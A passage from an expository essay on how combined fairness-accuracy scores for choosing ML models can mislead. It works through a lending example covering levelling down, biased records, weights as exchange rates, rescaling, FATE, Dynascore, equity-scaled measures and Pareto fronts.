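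Mittelstadt and colleagues survey several egalitarian replies. Strict egalitarians accept the conclusion because they think inequality is bad even when it has no bad effects. On their view, even abolishing public housing, an example from Derek Parfit, would be good in one respect. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value both equality and welfare and can say that a levelled-down outcome is better in one way but worse overall. Campbell Brown asks the objectors what they mean by "better in a respect". Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen interpret the principle of equality as already including a preference for states in which everyone is better off.

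Levelling down can also have good effects. When a lawsuit tried to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had ruled, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support. But Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Both places took something away from everybody, and the difference lay in why they did it and what people understood by it. The effect of levelling down also depends on whether places are limited. If there are only twenty interviews, refusing one candidate frees a place for another, who may be from the other group. The lender has no fixed number of loans, so refusing 80 people in group A does nothing for group B.

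The pluralist reply seems right as a defence of equality, but it doesn't justify the lender's score. A pluralist can accept that the levelled-down model is better in one respect and still rank it below the baseline, whereas the score ranks it first. Only a strict egalitarian would have to welcome the smaller gap regardless of the losses, and a strict egalitarian would have no reason to include an accuracy term. The argument from good effects requires evidence of those effects, which an automated search for the highest score doesn't check.

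### Gaps and worst groups

The fairness term can use the rate of whichever group fares worst instead of the gap. This is close to maximin, the philosophical principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. With the same equal weights as before, the lender's four models compare as follows.

| Model | 1 − gap | Worst group's true positive rate | Score using 1 − gap | Score using the worst rate |
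|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Repaired | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.845 |
| Levelled-down | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Approve-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Refusing qualified people in group A no longer raises the score, and the levelled-down model drops from first place to joint last. The approve-all model easily scores highest on the worst-group term, because it never turns away a qualified applicant and the true positive rate doesn't count people who borrow and then default. Only the accuracy term keeps it from ranking first overall.

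The worst group's accuracy would take them into account. On that measure the four models score 0.80, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50, which puts approve-all last. However, accuracy treats refusing a good applicant and lending to a future defaulter as equally bad, and using the true positive rate was meant to avoid that sort of judgement.

Worst-group measures also don't show how far the other groups are ahead. If the repaired model went on to accept every qualified applicant in group A, the gap would double from 0.10 to 0.20, but the worst group's rate would stay at 0.80. Someone who thinks inequality matters in itself will object, and an applicant in group B may too, so the gap is still worth reporting. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept gap measures as a diagnostic but object to using them to choose models. For the lender, the worst group's true positive rate is the better measure to optimise, and the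 gap is useful to check afterwards.

### Biased records

Accuracy and the true positive rate both depend on recorded outcomes, so a biased record distorts both terms. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score. This is label bias, in which the recorded outcome (the "label") differs from the real one, and differs more for one group.

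Suppose that 20 of the 100 group B applicants the lender recorded as unqualified would have repaid. Clerks logged late payments for these 20 that they would have overlooked for group A. The baseline learned this pattern and rejects 18 of the 20. A developer then corrects the model so that it accepts all 20.

| Model | Measured against | Accuracy | Gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The records | 0.880 | 0.20 | 0.840 |
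| Baseline | The truth | 0.864 | 0.30 | 0.782 |
| Corrected | The records | 0.862 | 0.20 | 0.831 |
| Corrected | The truth | 0.882 | 0.15 | 0.866 |

The records make the baseline look better than it is on both terms. They also obscure the correction, because they count the 18 people as mistaken approvals and leave them out of the measured true positive rate. The real score rises by 0.084 while the measured score falls by 0.009, so a search using the measured score would reject the corrected model. Replacing the gap with the worst group's true positive rate wouldn't help, since that rate is calculated from the same records.

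Demographic parity is more reliable here because it doesn't use outcomes. The baseline's acceptance gap is 0.10 regardless of what the clerks recorded. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that, under label bias and with enough data, a model's demographic parity gap is the same on the biased data as on fair data. If the true base rates are equal, minimising that gap moves the model towards a fair one.

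A fairness term can fail under selection bias, where the data leave out some groups more than others. There may have been selection bias in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report people of other nationalities.

Suppose that the lender's files are missing 50 of the 100 qualified applicants in group B. A lender that made no mistakes would accept 50 of the remaining 150, or 33%, against 50% in group A, so a perfectly fair model has a gap of 0.17. Closing the gap by raising group B's acceptance rate would mean approving 25 people who will default. Favier and colleagues prove that a perfectly fair model has such a gap whenever selection works against one group's positive cases but not the other's, unless the model's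 inputs carry no information about the outcome, and that minimising the gap therefore overshoots the fair model.

Their simulations broadly agree with the theory. They generated fair artificial data, injected increasing amounts of each bias, trained several standard methods on the result and tested them on the fair data, repeating everything ten times. Adversarial debiasing, which adjusts a model during training, removed the disparity well under label bias but did worse under selection bias. Reweighing the training data should in theory suit selection bias, but it did less well than expected, and they can only guess why. The theory also assumes that the bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome, whereas real bias often depends on other things too. In the lending example, the model can recognise the people whom the clerks marked down, so this assumption fails.

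A developer who suspects that the records are biased has to ask how the bias arose before choosing a fairness measure. The data alone usually aren't enough to tell. Favier and colleagues derive conditions that can rule out some explanations, but several different biases could have produced the same dataset.

### When groups should be treated differently

Accepting the 18 applicants means interpreting a late payment differently depending on whose file it is in. Many fairness tests would count that as bias, particularly tests of language models, which often change the group named in a question and check that the answer stays the same. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating all groups alike.

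Sometimes the correct answer does depend on the group. American law compels men but not women to register for a military draft, and it lets some religious employers prefer members of their own faith. Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell when such differences matter. Four sets concern facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. In each set, 1,000 questions call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 call for treating them the same. They compute two measures:

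difference awareness = correct distinctions / all questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated the same)

Random guessing scores one third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. The two measures penalize different mistakes. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always distinguishes, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 on contextual awareness.

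The team tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked fairest on established benchmarks, where they scored between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The team then tested three of the larger models with four published prompts that tell a model to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and fell most on the questions about values. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the prompts made models more likely to grant asylum to one group than to refuse both. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

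These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The questions are multiple-choice and lean towards American law and Western norms. Half of them assume disputed values, for instance that employers should make extra efforts to recruit groups under-represented in a job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and generally advise against averaging the eight sets into one number. The prompt experiment is still worrying for anyone designing a combined score. If the fairness term is a benchmark that rewards treating everybody alike, a developer can raise it by making the model deny real differences, and a short instruction may be enough.

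### A procedure for choosing

Barr and colleagues offer a flowchart for picking a fairness measure, built on twelve criteria. A shorter procedure covers most of the problems above:

1. Name the harm.
2. Name who bears it.
3. Pick a measure that improves when the harm shrinks.
4. Write down the cheapest way to improve the measure without reducing the harm.

An appendix to Mittelstadt and colleagues' paper matches common measures to the harms they track, which helps with the first three steps. The table below lists three of its cases and adds the fourth step.

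| Decision | Harm, and who bears it | Usual measure | Cheapest way to satisfy it without reducing the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | A missed cancer, for the patient | Equal opportunity | Miss more cancers in the better-served group |
| Police face matching | A false match, for an innocent person | Equal false positive rates | Falsely match more people in the other group |
| Hiring, where past records are prejudiced | No interview, for a capable applicant | Demographic parity | Interview people at random from the under-selected group |

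In the lender's case, the harm is refusing loans to people who would have repaid them, most often people in group B. If the lender trusts its records, the worst group's true positive rate is a reasonable measure. The easiest way to raise that rate is to lower group B's cut-off, but this also approves more people who will default and end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. So the lender should report each group's false positive rate next to the measure and check it whenever the score goes up. If the lender doesn't trust its records, it should take a sample of group B's rejected files and find out what the late payments actually were.

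## Setting the scales and the weights

Whatever fairness measure the lender picks, the combined score needs a weight for it. Equal weights of 0.5 look like a decision that accuracy and fairness matter equally, but a weight can't express that. It sets an exchange rate, meaning how much accuracy a model can lose in return for a better fairness term without lowering its score. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on 1 − gap,

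exchange rate = (1 − w) / w points of accuracy per point of gap

where a point is 0.01 on either scale. Equal weights give an exchange rate of 1, so a model that narrows the gap by one point can make ten more mistakes per 1,000 applicants and keep the same score. A lender may or may not want that trade, and the phrase "equally important" doesn't settle it.

### Where the ranking changes

The accuracy weight at which the levelled-down and repaired models swap places follows from their scores:

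repaired = 0.89w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 − 0.01w

levelled-down = 0.80w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 0.20w

The levelled-down model is 9 points less accurate than the repaired model, but its gap is 10 points smaller. It therefore scores higher whenever a point of gap is worth more than 0.9 points of accuracy. This happens when 0.10 > 0.19w, so w must be below 10/19, or about 0.526.

A weight of 0.55 would therefore put the repaired model first. But the levelled-down model would still beat the baseline, by 0.89 to 0.844, and a search that can't collect better data would still choose it. Each refusal of a qualified person in group A narrows the gap by 2.5 times as much as it lowers accuracy, so it raises the score at any exchange rate above 0.4. The accuracy weight has to exceed 5/7, or about 0.714, to remove this incentive. That threshold depends on there being 400 qualified people in group A among the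 1,000 applicants. With 200 it would be 5/6, so a weight that removes the incentive on one dataset may not remove it on another.

The thresholds also depend on how the developer expresses the disparity. Suppose the fairness term is the lower true positive rate divided by the higher one, as in the 80% rule. The repaired model then gets 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.889 instead of 0.90, the levelled-down model still gets 1, and the threshold between them rises from 0.526 to 0.552. At an accuracy weight of 0.54, using this ratio instead of the difference between the rates changes the top-ranked model from the repaired one to the levelled-down one.

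### Spread matters as much as weight

A term that barely varies between candidates can't affect their ranking much, however large its weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examines this problem in composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one number, often to rank countries or institutions. It argues that practitioners choose weights as if weights measured importance, though they know otherwise. It proposes comparing each variable's intended importance with its effective importance, which is based on the share of the total score's variance that the variable accounts for. In most of the cases it examined, no set of weights would have given the variables their intended importance.

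If two terms vary independently, each contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the score. The lender's terms aren't independent, but the calculation still gives a rough estimate of each term's share. Across the baseline, repaired and levelled-down models, the fairness term's standard deviation is about twice that of accuracy, so with equal weights it contributes about 80% of the variance. Adding the approve-all model without changing the weights raises accuracy's share to about 78%, because that model's accuracy is very low.

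### A useless candidate can decide the winner

Developers often try to equalise the spreads by rescaling. Min-max rescaling gives the worst candidate on each term 0 and the best candidate 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With equal weights on the rescaled terms, the lender gets these results.

| Model | 1 − gap, rescaled | Accuracy, rescaled over all four | Score, all four | Accuracy, rescaled without approve-all | Score, without approve-all |
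|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.974 | 0.487 | 0.889 | 0.444 |
| Repaired | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Levelled-down | 1 | 0.769 | 0.885 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Approve-all | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | – | – |

Adding approve-all to the pool changes the winner from the repaired model, which had won easily, to the levelled-down model, and approve-all itself beats the baseline. It widens the accuracy range from 0.09 to 0.39, so each point of accuracy adds less than a quarter as much to the score as before. The exchange rate rises from 0.45 to 1.95 points of accuracy per point of gap, passing the 0.9 at which the two leading models swap places. Anyone could therefore change the winner on a public leaderboard by submitting a model that nobody would use.

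Z-scores, which divide by the standard deviation instead of the range, have the same weakness. They give an exchange rate of 1.91 with approve-all and 0.49 without it. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores. One alternative it describes is to measure each value against a fixed reference.

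The lender could fix its scales in advance, for example by running the accuracy scale from 0.80 to 0.90 and the gap scale from 0.20 to 0. Adding a new candidate then can't change the other candidates' scores. With equal weights, these endpoints imply an exchange rate of 0.5, so the lender is still deciding how much accuracy to trade for fairness when it chooses them, but it does so before seeing the candidates.

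### FATE

FATE, short for Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency, avoids dependence on the pool by comparing each model with a single baseline. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, proposed it for medical imaging. The developer computes the relative change in accuracy, computes the relative change in a fairness gap, and subtracts λ times the second from the first:

FATE = (new accuracy − baseline accuracy) / baseline accuracy − λ × (new gap − baseline gap) / baseline gap

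Xu and colleagues set λ to 1 for simplicity. One point of gap then counts as much as 4.4 points of accuracy for the lender, which is the baseline accuracy divided by the baseline gap (0.88 / 0.20). The levelled-down model scores 0.909, approve-all scores 0.568 and the repaired model comes third with 0.511. The repaired model scores higher than the levelled-down one only if λ is below about 0.2.

The exchange rate becomes extreme when the baseline gap is small. On ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, Xu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary network, using gender as the group. Accuracy fell from 92.52% to 89.11%. The gap in true negative rates, the share of negative cases that the model gets right, fell from 0.85 points to 0.69. FATE was nevertheless clearly positive:

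(89.11 − 92.52) / 92.52 − (0.69 − 0.85) / 0.85 = −0.037 + 0.188 = 0.151

At these values, one point of gap counts as much as about 109 points of accuracy, which is more than accuracy's full range of 100 points. Accuracy could have fallen to about 75% before FATE turned negative. For the gap in true positive rates, which started at 6.12 points, the same λ makes one point of gap count as much as about 15 points of accuracy.

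FATE gives the most credit for a reduction of a given size when the gap is already close to zero and so does little harm. There is still a case for using relative changes, since halving a gap can be an achievement whatever its size.

Small gaps are also hard to measure. On another skin dataset, Fitzpatrick-17k, Xu and colleagues tried three strengths of the fairness penalty in training. Accuracy stayed between 84.6% and 84.8%, while FATE for the gap in true negative rates went from −0.29 to 0.49 and then to −0.13. *Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also used FATE with λ = 1, with the F1-score as its measure of accuracy. In one comparison, the baseline gap was 0.0058. One method widened it by 0.001 and got a FATE of −0.324, with a standard deviation of 0.526 over three runs. For all seven methods in that comparison,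 the average FATE on this gap was smaller than its standard deviation, so the ranking was mostly noise.

Xu and colleagues say that FATE should accompany separate accuracy and fairness measures, which they also report. But a reader who looks only at the FATE column could easily miss the three-point drop in accuracy.

### Dynascore

Dynascore estimates an exchange rate from the submitted models, rather than fixing λ, and lets the user change that rate. It is the ranking score of Dynaboard, a platform for evaluating language models that Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *Dynaboard* (2021). The platform measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To measure fairness, it alters the test sentences, for instance replacing "he" with "they" or "James" with "Jamal", and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Ma and colleagues worried that this would give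 people a false sense of fairness, but preferred an imperfect measure to none.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Reverse any measure where less is better, so that memory used becomes memory saved.
2. Sort the models by performance. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in the other measure by the difference in performance, and ignore the sign.
3. Average these ratios to get the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS), and divide the measure by it to convert it into units of performance.
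4. Take a weighted average, with half the weight on performance by default and the other half split equally among the remaining measures.

Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because equal weights would favour degenerate models that are fast and use almost no memory. With five measures, fairness gets one-eighth. They rejected z-scores after seeing a similar problem. On the hate-speech task, a baseline that always gives the most common answer had an average z-score of 0.24, slightly above the 0.23 for DeBERTa, the most accurate model.

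For the lender's accuracy and fairness terms, the three ratios are 10, 2.5 and 0, so the AMRS is about 4.2. With half the weight on each term, the repaired model scores highest at 0.553, followed by the baseline at 0.536 and the levelled-down model at 0.52. The order is sensible, but the reason for it is odd. The ratio of 10 comes from comparing the repaired model with the baseline, and the repaired model is better on both terms. Because the method ignores the sign, it treats this joint improvement as a trade-off and gives fairness a low value relative to accuracy.

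The estimate is also sensitive to near-ties in accuracy. If someone submits a fifth model with an accuracy of 0.881 and a gap of 0.10, its comparison with the baseline gives a ratio of 100. The AMRS rises to about 26, and a point of gap is worth 0.04 points of accuracy instead of 0.24. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adding models changes the scores, and that the cut-off for ignoring tiny differences in performance can affect the ranking. They describe the default rates as a starting point.

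Dynaboard shows every measure in its own column next to the total. Users can change the weights on the measures and the datasets, and the ranking updates immediately. Doubling the weight on a measure has the same effect as halving its AMRS, so users are setting their own exchange rates. In Ma and colleagues' example, shifting weight towards speed and memory moves FastText, a small and much less accurate model, into third place in sentiment analysis. Adjustable weights are useful to someone who knows what they want, but most people will probably see only the default ranking.

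### Equity-scaled measures

Some scores have no visible weight at all. Equity-scaled AUC, common in medical imaging, divides a model's overall performance by a penalty for differences between groups:

equity-scaled AUC = AUC / (1 + sum over groups of |AUC − group's AUC|)

AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Fair-MoE* (2025) presents the measure as showing whether a fairness gain strikes an acceptable balance with performance, and *FairEnc* (2026) uses the same formula for glaucoma detection. The formula already sets what counts as acceptable. When the score is 0.90, each point added to the sum lowers it as much as losing 0.9 points of AUC would, and this rate always equals the score.

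The same construction works with accuracy in place of AUC. The lender's baseline has an overall accuracy of 0.88 and group accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, so it scores 0.88 / 1.10 = 0.80. The levelled-down model has an accuracy of 0.80 in both groups and also scores 0.80. The repaired model scores about 0.85. Equity scaling therefore correctly ranks the repaired model first, but it does not penalize the levelled-down model for refusing 80 qualified people. With two groups, any loss of accuracy in the better-served group raises the score if that group's share of the population is smaller than the score. Here the better-served group, A, is 80% of the applicants and the score is 0.80, so the lower overall accuracy and the smaller gap between groups cancel exactly. If the groups were the same size, levelling down would raise the score.

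For example, *FairSeg* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applied equity scaling to the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a predicted region in an image overlaps the true one. The paper compared methods for outlining parts of the optic nerve, with patients grouped by preferred language.

| Method | English | Spanish | Other languages | Overall Dice | Equity-scaled Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
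| GroupDRO | 0.8684 | 0.9085 | 0.8849 | 0.8702 | 0.8250 |
| Fair error-bound scaling | 0.8670 | 0.9034 | 0.8794 | 0.8684 | 0.8291 |

GroupDRO is better for all three groups and overall, but it has a worse equity-scaled score. Most of its penalty comes from doing well for Spanish speakers, who make up 1.5% of the dataset. The differences are small and could be due to chance, but the reversal follows from the formula and would happen with any amount of data.

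Metrics with similar names can also penalize disparity differently. *FairMedFM* (2024) divides by 1 plus the standard deviation across groups rather than 1 plus the sum of deviations, which typically halves the penalty when there are two groups. Tian and colleagues chose the sum, and so a larger penalty, because the standard deviation made too little difference to the scores. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) prints the formula with a minus sign in the denominator. This may be a misprint, but a developer who copied it would reward larger disparities.

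*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) measures fairness with equity-scaled AUC. A model can improve on that measure just by becoming more accurate, even if the differences between groups stay the same. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) instead examines AUC, the AUC gap and the demographic parity gap side by side, because they may point to different conclusions.

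### Choosing a weight and testing it

A number such as λ = 3 means little until it is translated into accuracy. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) let stakeholders assign weights to eight fairness measures, and λ sets how much the weighted total counts against prediction error. On data about reoffending, training with λ = 3 lowered accuracy by about half a point when the target was equal predictions across groups, and by nearly four points when the target was equal predictions among people who did reoffend. Rahman and colleagues chose among settings by a rule that is easier to understand. They took the setting with the best value on the stakeholder's measure among those that lost at most five points of accuracy.

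The easiest way to see whether a winner depends on one particular weighting is to map the winner under every combination of weights. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) does this for search systems, using Dynascore with accuracy, cost and speed. The cheapest system won only when accuracy had almost no weight. The largest version of another system never won on one benchmark but won most often on a second. This method works equally well with a fairness term.

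Whether the terms should be added at all is a separate question, but a developer who does add them can set and test the weight as follows:

1. Fix the units and the endpoints of each scale before looking at the candidates.
2. Ask the people responsible how many extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants they would accept to close the gap by one point. Divide by ten to get the exchange rate, r, and set w = 1 / (1 + r).
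3. Keep the whole range of their answers.
4. For each pair of models where neither is better on both terms, divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in the gap. The result is the exchange rate at which they swap places.
5. Check whether any of these rates falls inside the range, then repeat the check with each candidate removed and with the measurements moved by their likely error.

Suppose the lender's managers give answers ranging from 3 to 8 extra mistakes. As the answer rises from 3 to 8, the exchange rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and the accuracy weight falls from 0.77 to 0.56.

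| Pair | Difference in accuracy | Difference in gap | Exchange rate at which they swap | Inside the managers' range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and levelled-down | 9 points | 10 points | 0.9 | No |
| Baseline and levelled-down | 8 points | 20 points | 0.4 | Yes |
| Baseline and approve-all | 38 points | 20 points | 1.9 | No |
| Repaired and approve-all | 39 points | 10 points | 3.9 | No |

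The repaired model wins throughout the range, but second place depends on which manager the lender listens to.

Measurement error makes first place less secure. Chance can easily move group B's measured rate by about 0.046. If the repaired model's true rate for group B were 0.754 instead of 0.80, its gap would be 0.146 and its accuracy 0.885. It would then swap places with the levelled-down model at an exchange rate of about 0.58, which is within the managers' range. Collecting more test data on group B would help the lender more than further debate about the weights.

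Using the worst group's true positive rate as the fairness term would also help. Even at 0.754, the repaired model scores higher than the levelled-down one on both terms, so it ranks higher at every weight. With the original figures, however, approve-all ranks first if the accuracy weight is below 20/59, or about 0.34.

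## Choosing the rule that combines the terms

Weights matter only if the lender adds its fairness and accuracy terms. It could combine them in other ways, and it doesn't need to combine them at all if one model is best on both. A simple plot of each model's fairness against its accuracy will show whether one is.

### Plotting the candidates

A plot with accuracy on one axis and the fairness term on the other shows each model as a point. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model beats on one term without scoring lower on the other. With 1 − gap as the fairness term, the baseline is not on the front because the repaired model is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Approve-all is not on it either, because the levelled-down model has the same gap of 0 and is much more accurate. A rule therefore only has to choose between the repaired and levelled-down models.

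The front changes with the fairness term. If the lender uses the worst group's true positive rate instead, the repaired model beats both the baseline and the levelled-down model on both terms. The only other model on the front is approve-all, with a true positive rate of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.50. A lender that rules out approving everyone is left with only the repaired model, so it doesn't need a rule for combining the terms.

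Narrow fronts also occur in real searches. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better versions of the software around a language-model agent. On a secure-coding benchmark, the front had two candidates in the early rounds, and by the last round one candidate was best on both objectives.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

Some conflict between fairness and accuracy is built in. If a developer picks the most accurate model from a fixed set, adding a fairness requirement can't make the chosen model more accurate on the same data. The loss in accuracy can be tiny, but its size has to be measured.

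*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studied programmes that can help only a fixed number of people. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental-health outreach to the 500 people most at risk of going back to jail. San Jose had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. In a fourth case, the team used public data to look for school fundraising requests likely to fail. The team kept the length of the list fixed and gave each group its own cut-off, so that the list reached the same share of those in need in every group. They then tested the result on later data.

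In an initial test in Johnson County, the adjustment lowered precision, the share of people on the list who really were at risk, by an average of 0.0006 across the models. That is less than one person in 500, and the standard deviation was 0.0087, or about four people in 500. In all four settings, precision differed by at most one percentage point. The disparities before the adjustment had been large, ranging from 50% higher recall (the true positive rate) for white people in Johnson County to as much as 250% among the Salvadoran students.

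The loss was probably small because the new cut-offs changed decisions only about borderline people. These programmes also had a fixed number of places to fill. The lender has no fixed number, so it can't count on such a small loss.

The trade-off is much steeper on other data. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) transform data to prevent anyone from recovering a person's group from it. On a dataset about crime in American communities, reducing the statistical distance between the groups from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.69. The recorded outcome was positive for 71% of one group and 18% of the other, so hiding the group also hid much of what predicts the outcome. On health records, the same method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by 3.9%.

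Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that accuracy and fairness are complements when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome. They assume that its scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group's share of the qualified − group's share of the unqualified)

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same true outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in the share of people who turn out to be qualified, among those with the same score. Both are weighted averages, with the most weight where the two groups overlap. The right-hand side is the "total unfairness budget", which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It is 0 only if the model makes no errors or the base rates are equal. Otherwise, some imbalance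 or miscalibration must remain.

Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data with more and more input features. The total fell along with the error, as the formula predicts. They also tried the fairness methods in Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew because accuracy fell.

The total can mislead, however, because positive and negative amounts cancel. Group B makes up a fifth of both the lender's qualified applicants and its unqualified ones, so the budget is 0 however many mistakes the model makes, but the baseline still has a gap of 0.20. The main offset in the formula comes from the rejected applicants, of whom 25% in group B would have repaid, compared with 10% in group A. Both differences mean that the lender holds group B to a higher standard, but they enter the identity with opposite signs,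 as −0.012 and +0.012. Elzayn and Goldin point out that such offsets occur and say they are not endorsing them. The identity is a good reason to improve accuracy, but doing so won't necessarily shrink the particular gap the lender tracks.

### The case for a weighted sum

When the front contains several models, most developers add the terms, usually because adding is simple. Kinney (2025) gives a better reason in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, drawn from economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining different people's preferences.

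Imagine that the lender has one adviser for each measure, who cares about nothing else. Each adviser has a utility function, u, which describes how good each value of the measure is. The lender doesn't yet know how its models will perform, so it is choosing between gambles. Kinney's condition is that if every adviser is indifferent between two gambles, the lender must be indifferent too. In symbols, for any two gambles μ and ν:

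if E_μ[u_M] = E_ν[u_M] for every measure M, then E_μ[overall value] = E_ν[overall value]

The theorem then implies that the overall value has to be a weighted sum of the utilities, plus a constant:

overall value = α + w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + …

Kinney's condition excludes, for example, a rule that scores a model by the lower of its two terms. Suppose a lender faces two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives it a model with both terms at 0.90 or a model with both at 0.80. The second gives it a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness term of 0.80, or the reverse. If each adviser's utility is just the value of its measure, both advisers expect 0.85 from either gamble and are indifferent. A weighted sum also averages 0.85 for both gambles. A lender that cared about the lower term would expect 0.85 from the first gamble and 0.80 from the second, so it would prefer the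 first even though both advisers are indifferent, which violates the condition. Under the condition, only the average utility of each measure can matter, not whether the high values occur together.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve have objected to this kind of condition when it is applied to people's welfare. They think what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is gone. In Kinney's version of the objection, two gambles can look equally good to every adviser beforehand even though only one risks a very unfair or very inaccurate model, and it seems reasonable to avoid that one.

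Kinney concedes that the objection is powerful when the utilities represent real people's well-being, since one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. But his advisers are imaginary. We would think a real person who cared only about the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, "viciously myopic", and nobody is wronged when such an adviser does badly.

This works for the Brier score, but less well when a term is the true positive rate of a particular group. Adding group A's rate to group B's means adding up the prospects of actual applicants, so the objection applies in its original form. The same is true of the worst group's rate. Kinney also acknowledges that the conclusion depends on his condition. John Weymark showed in 1993 that a different condition, that the lender must prefer a gamble that every adviser strictly prefers, doesn't require a weighted sum.

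### What the argument leaves open

Accepting the condition doesn't commit the lender to adding accuracy to 1 − gap. The theorem is about utilities, and a utility can be a curved function of its measure. Suppose the lender thinks large gaps are much worse than small ones, and replaces 1 − gap with 1 − 5 × gap². The score still has the form that Kinney defends. The two formulas agree at gaps of 0 and 0.20, but a gap of 0.10 now counts as 0.95 instead of 0.90. With equal weights, the repaired model scores 0.92 and the levelled-down model still scores 0.90, so the repaired model now ranks above the levelled-down one.

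Some rules that don't look like sums still rank models as a sum would. Multiplying two terms gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, and the harmonic mean gives the same ranking as adding −1/accuracy and −1/fairness. Kinney also allows utilities that depend on several measures at once, for instance because fairness matters more when accuracy is low. With that allowance, even the lower of the two terms can enter the sum as a utility of its own, so the theorem excludes very little.

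It is useful in practice because it shows which choices people should argue about. The curves and the weights express values, and Kinney leaves them to public and private deliberation. His condition alone doesn't require the weights to be positive.

His own example shows how much the utility curves matter. He computed three measures for COMPAS on about 7,200 records from Broward County, Florida. The Brier score was −0.459, a second accuracy measure based on logarithms was −0.740, and the fairness measure, equal opportunity, was −0.145, which is the negative of the gap in error rates between Black and other defendants. For all three, 0 is perfect. He first defined each utility as one divided by the size of the measure, which gave 2.18, 1.35 and 6.90. With these utilities, COMPAS rates highest for someone who cares only about equal opportunity, even though the tool is best known for its unfairness.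 When he used a logarithm for the fairness utility instead, it fell to 1.93, and COMPAS then rated highest for someone who cares only about the Brier score.

The theorem also doesn't cover optimisation. It describes how a person should value given amounts of accuracy and fairness, and takes the measures of both as given. If the levelled-down model scores a perfect 1 on the fairness measure, that 1 goes into the sum. Somebody could therefore have exactly the preferences that Kinney describes and still be wrong to let an automated search maximise a score computed from those measures.

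### Models that no weight selects

Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, object to using weighted sums to search for models. They want a rule to select only models that are at least weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is better on every term. They also want it to reach every model on the Pareto front, given suitable weights. A weighted sum meets the first requirement but not the second. Training with a fairness penalty has the same problem because it also relies on a weighted sum.

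In an example with three models, P, Q and R, no model beats another on both fairness and accuracy, so all three are on the Pareto front.

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness term (1 − gap) | Weighted sum, with weight w on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.20w |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.04w |
| R | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.15w |

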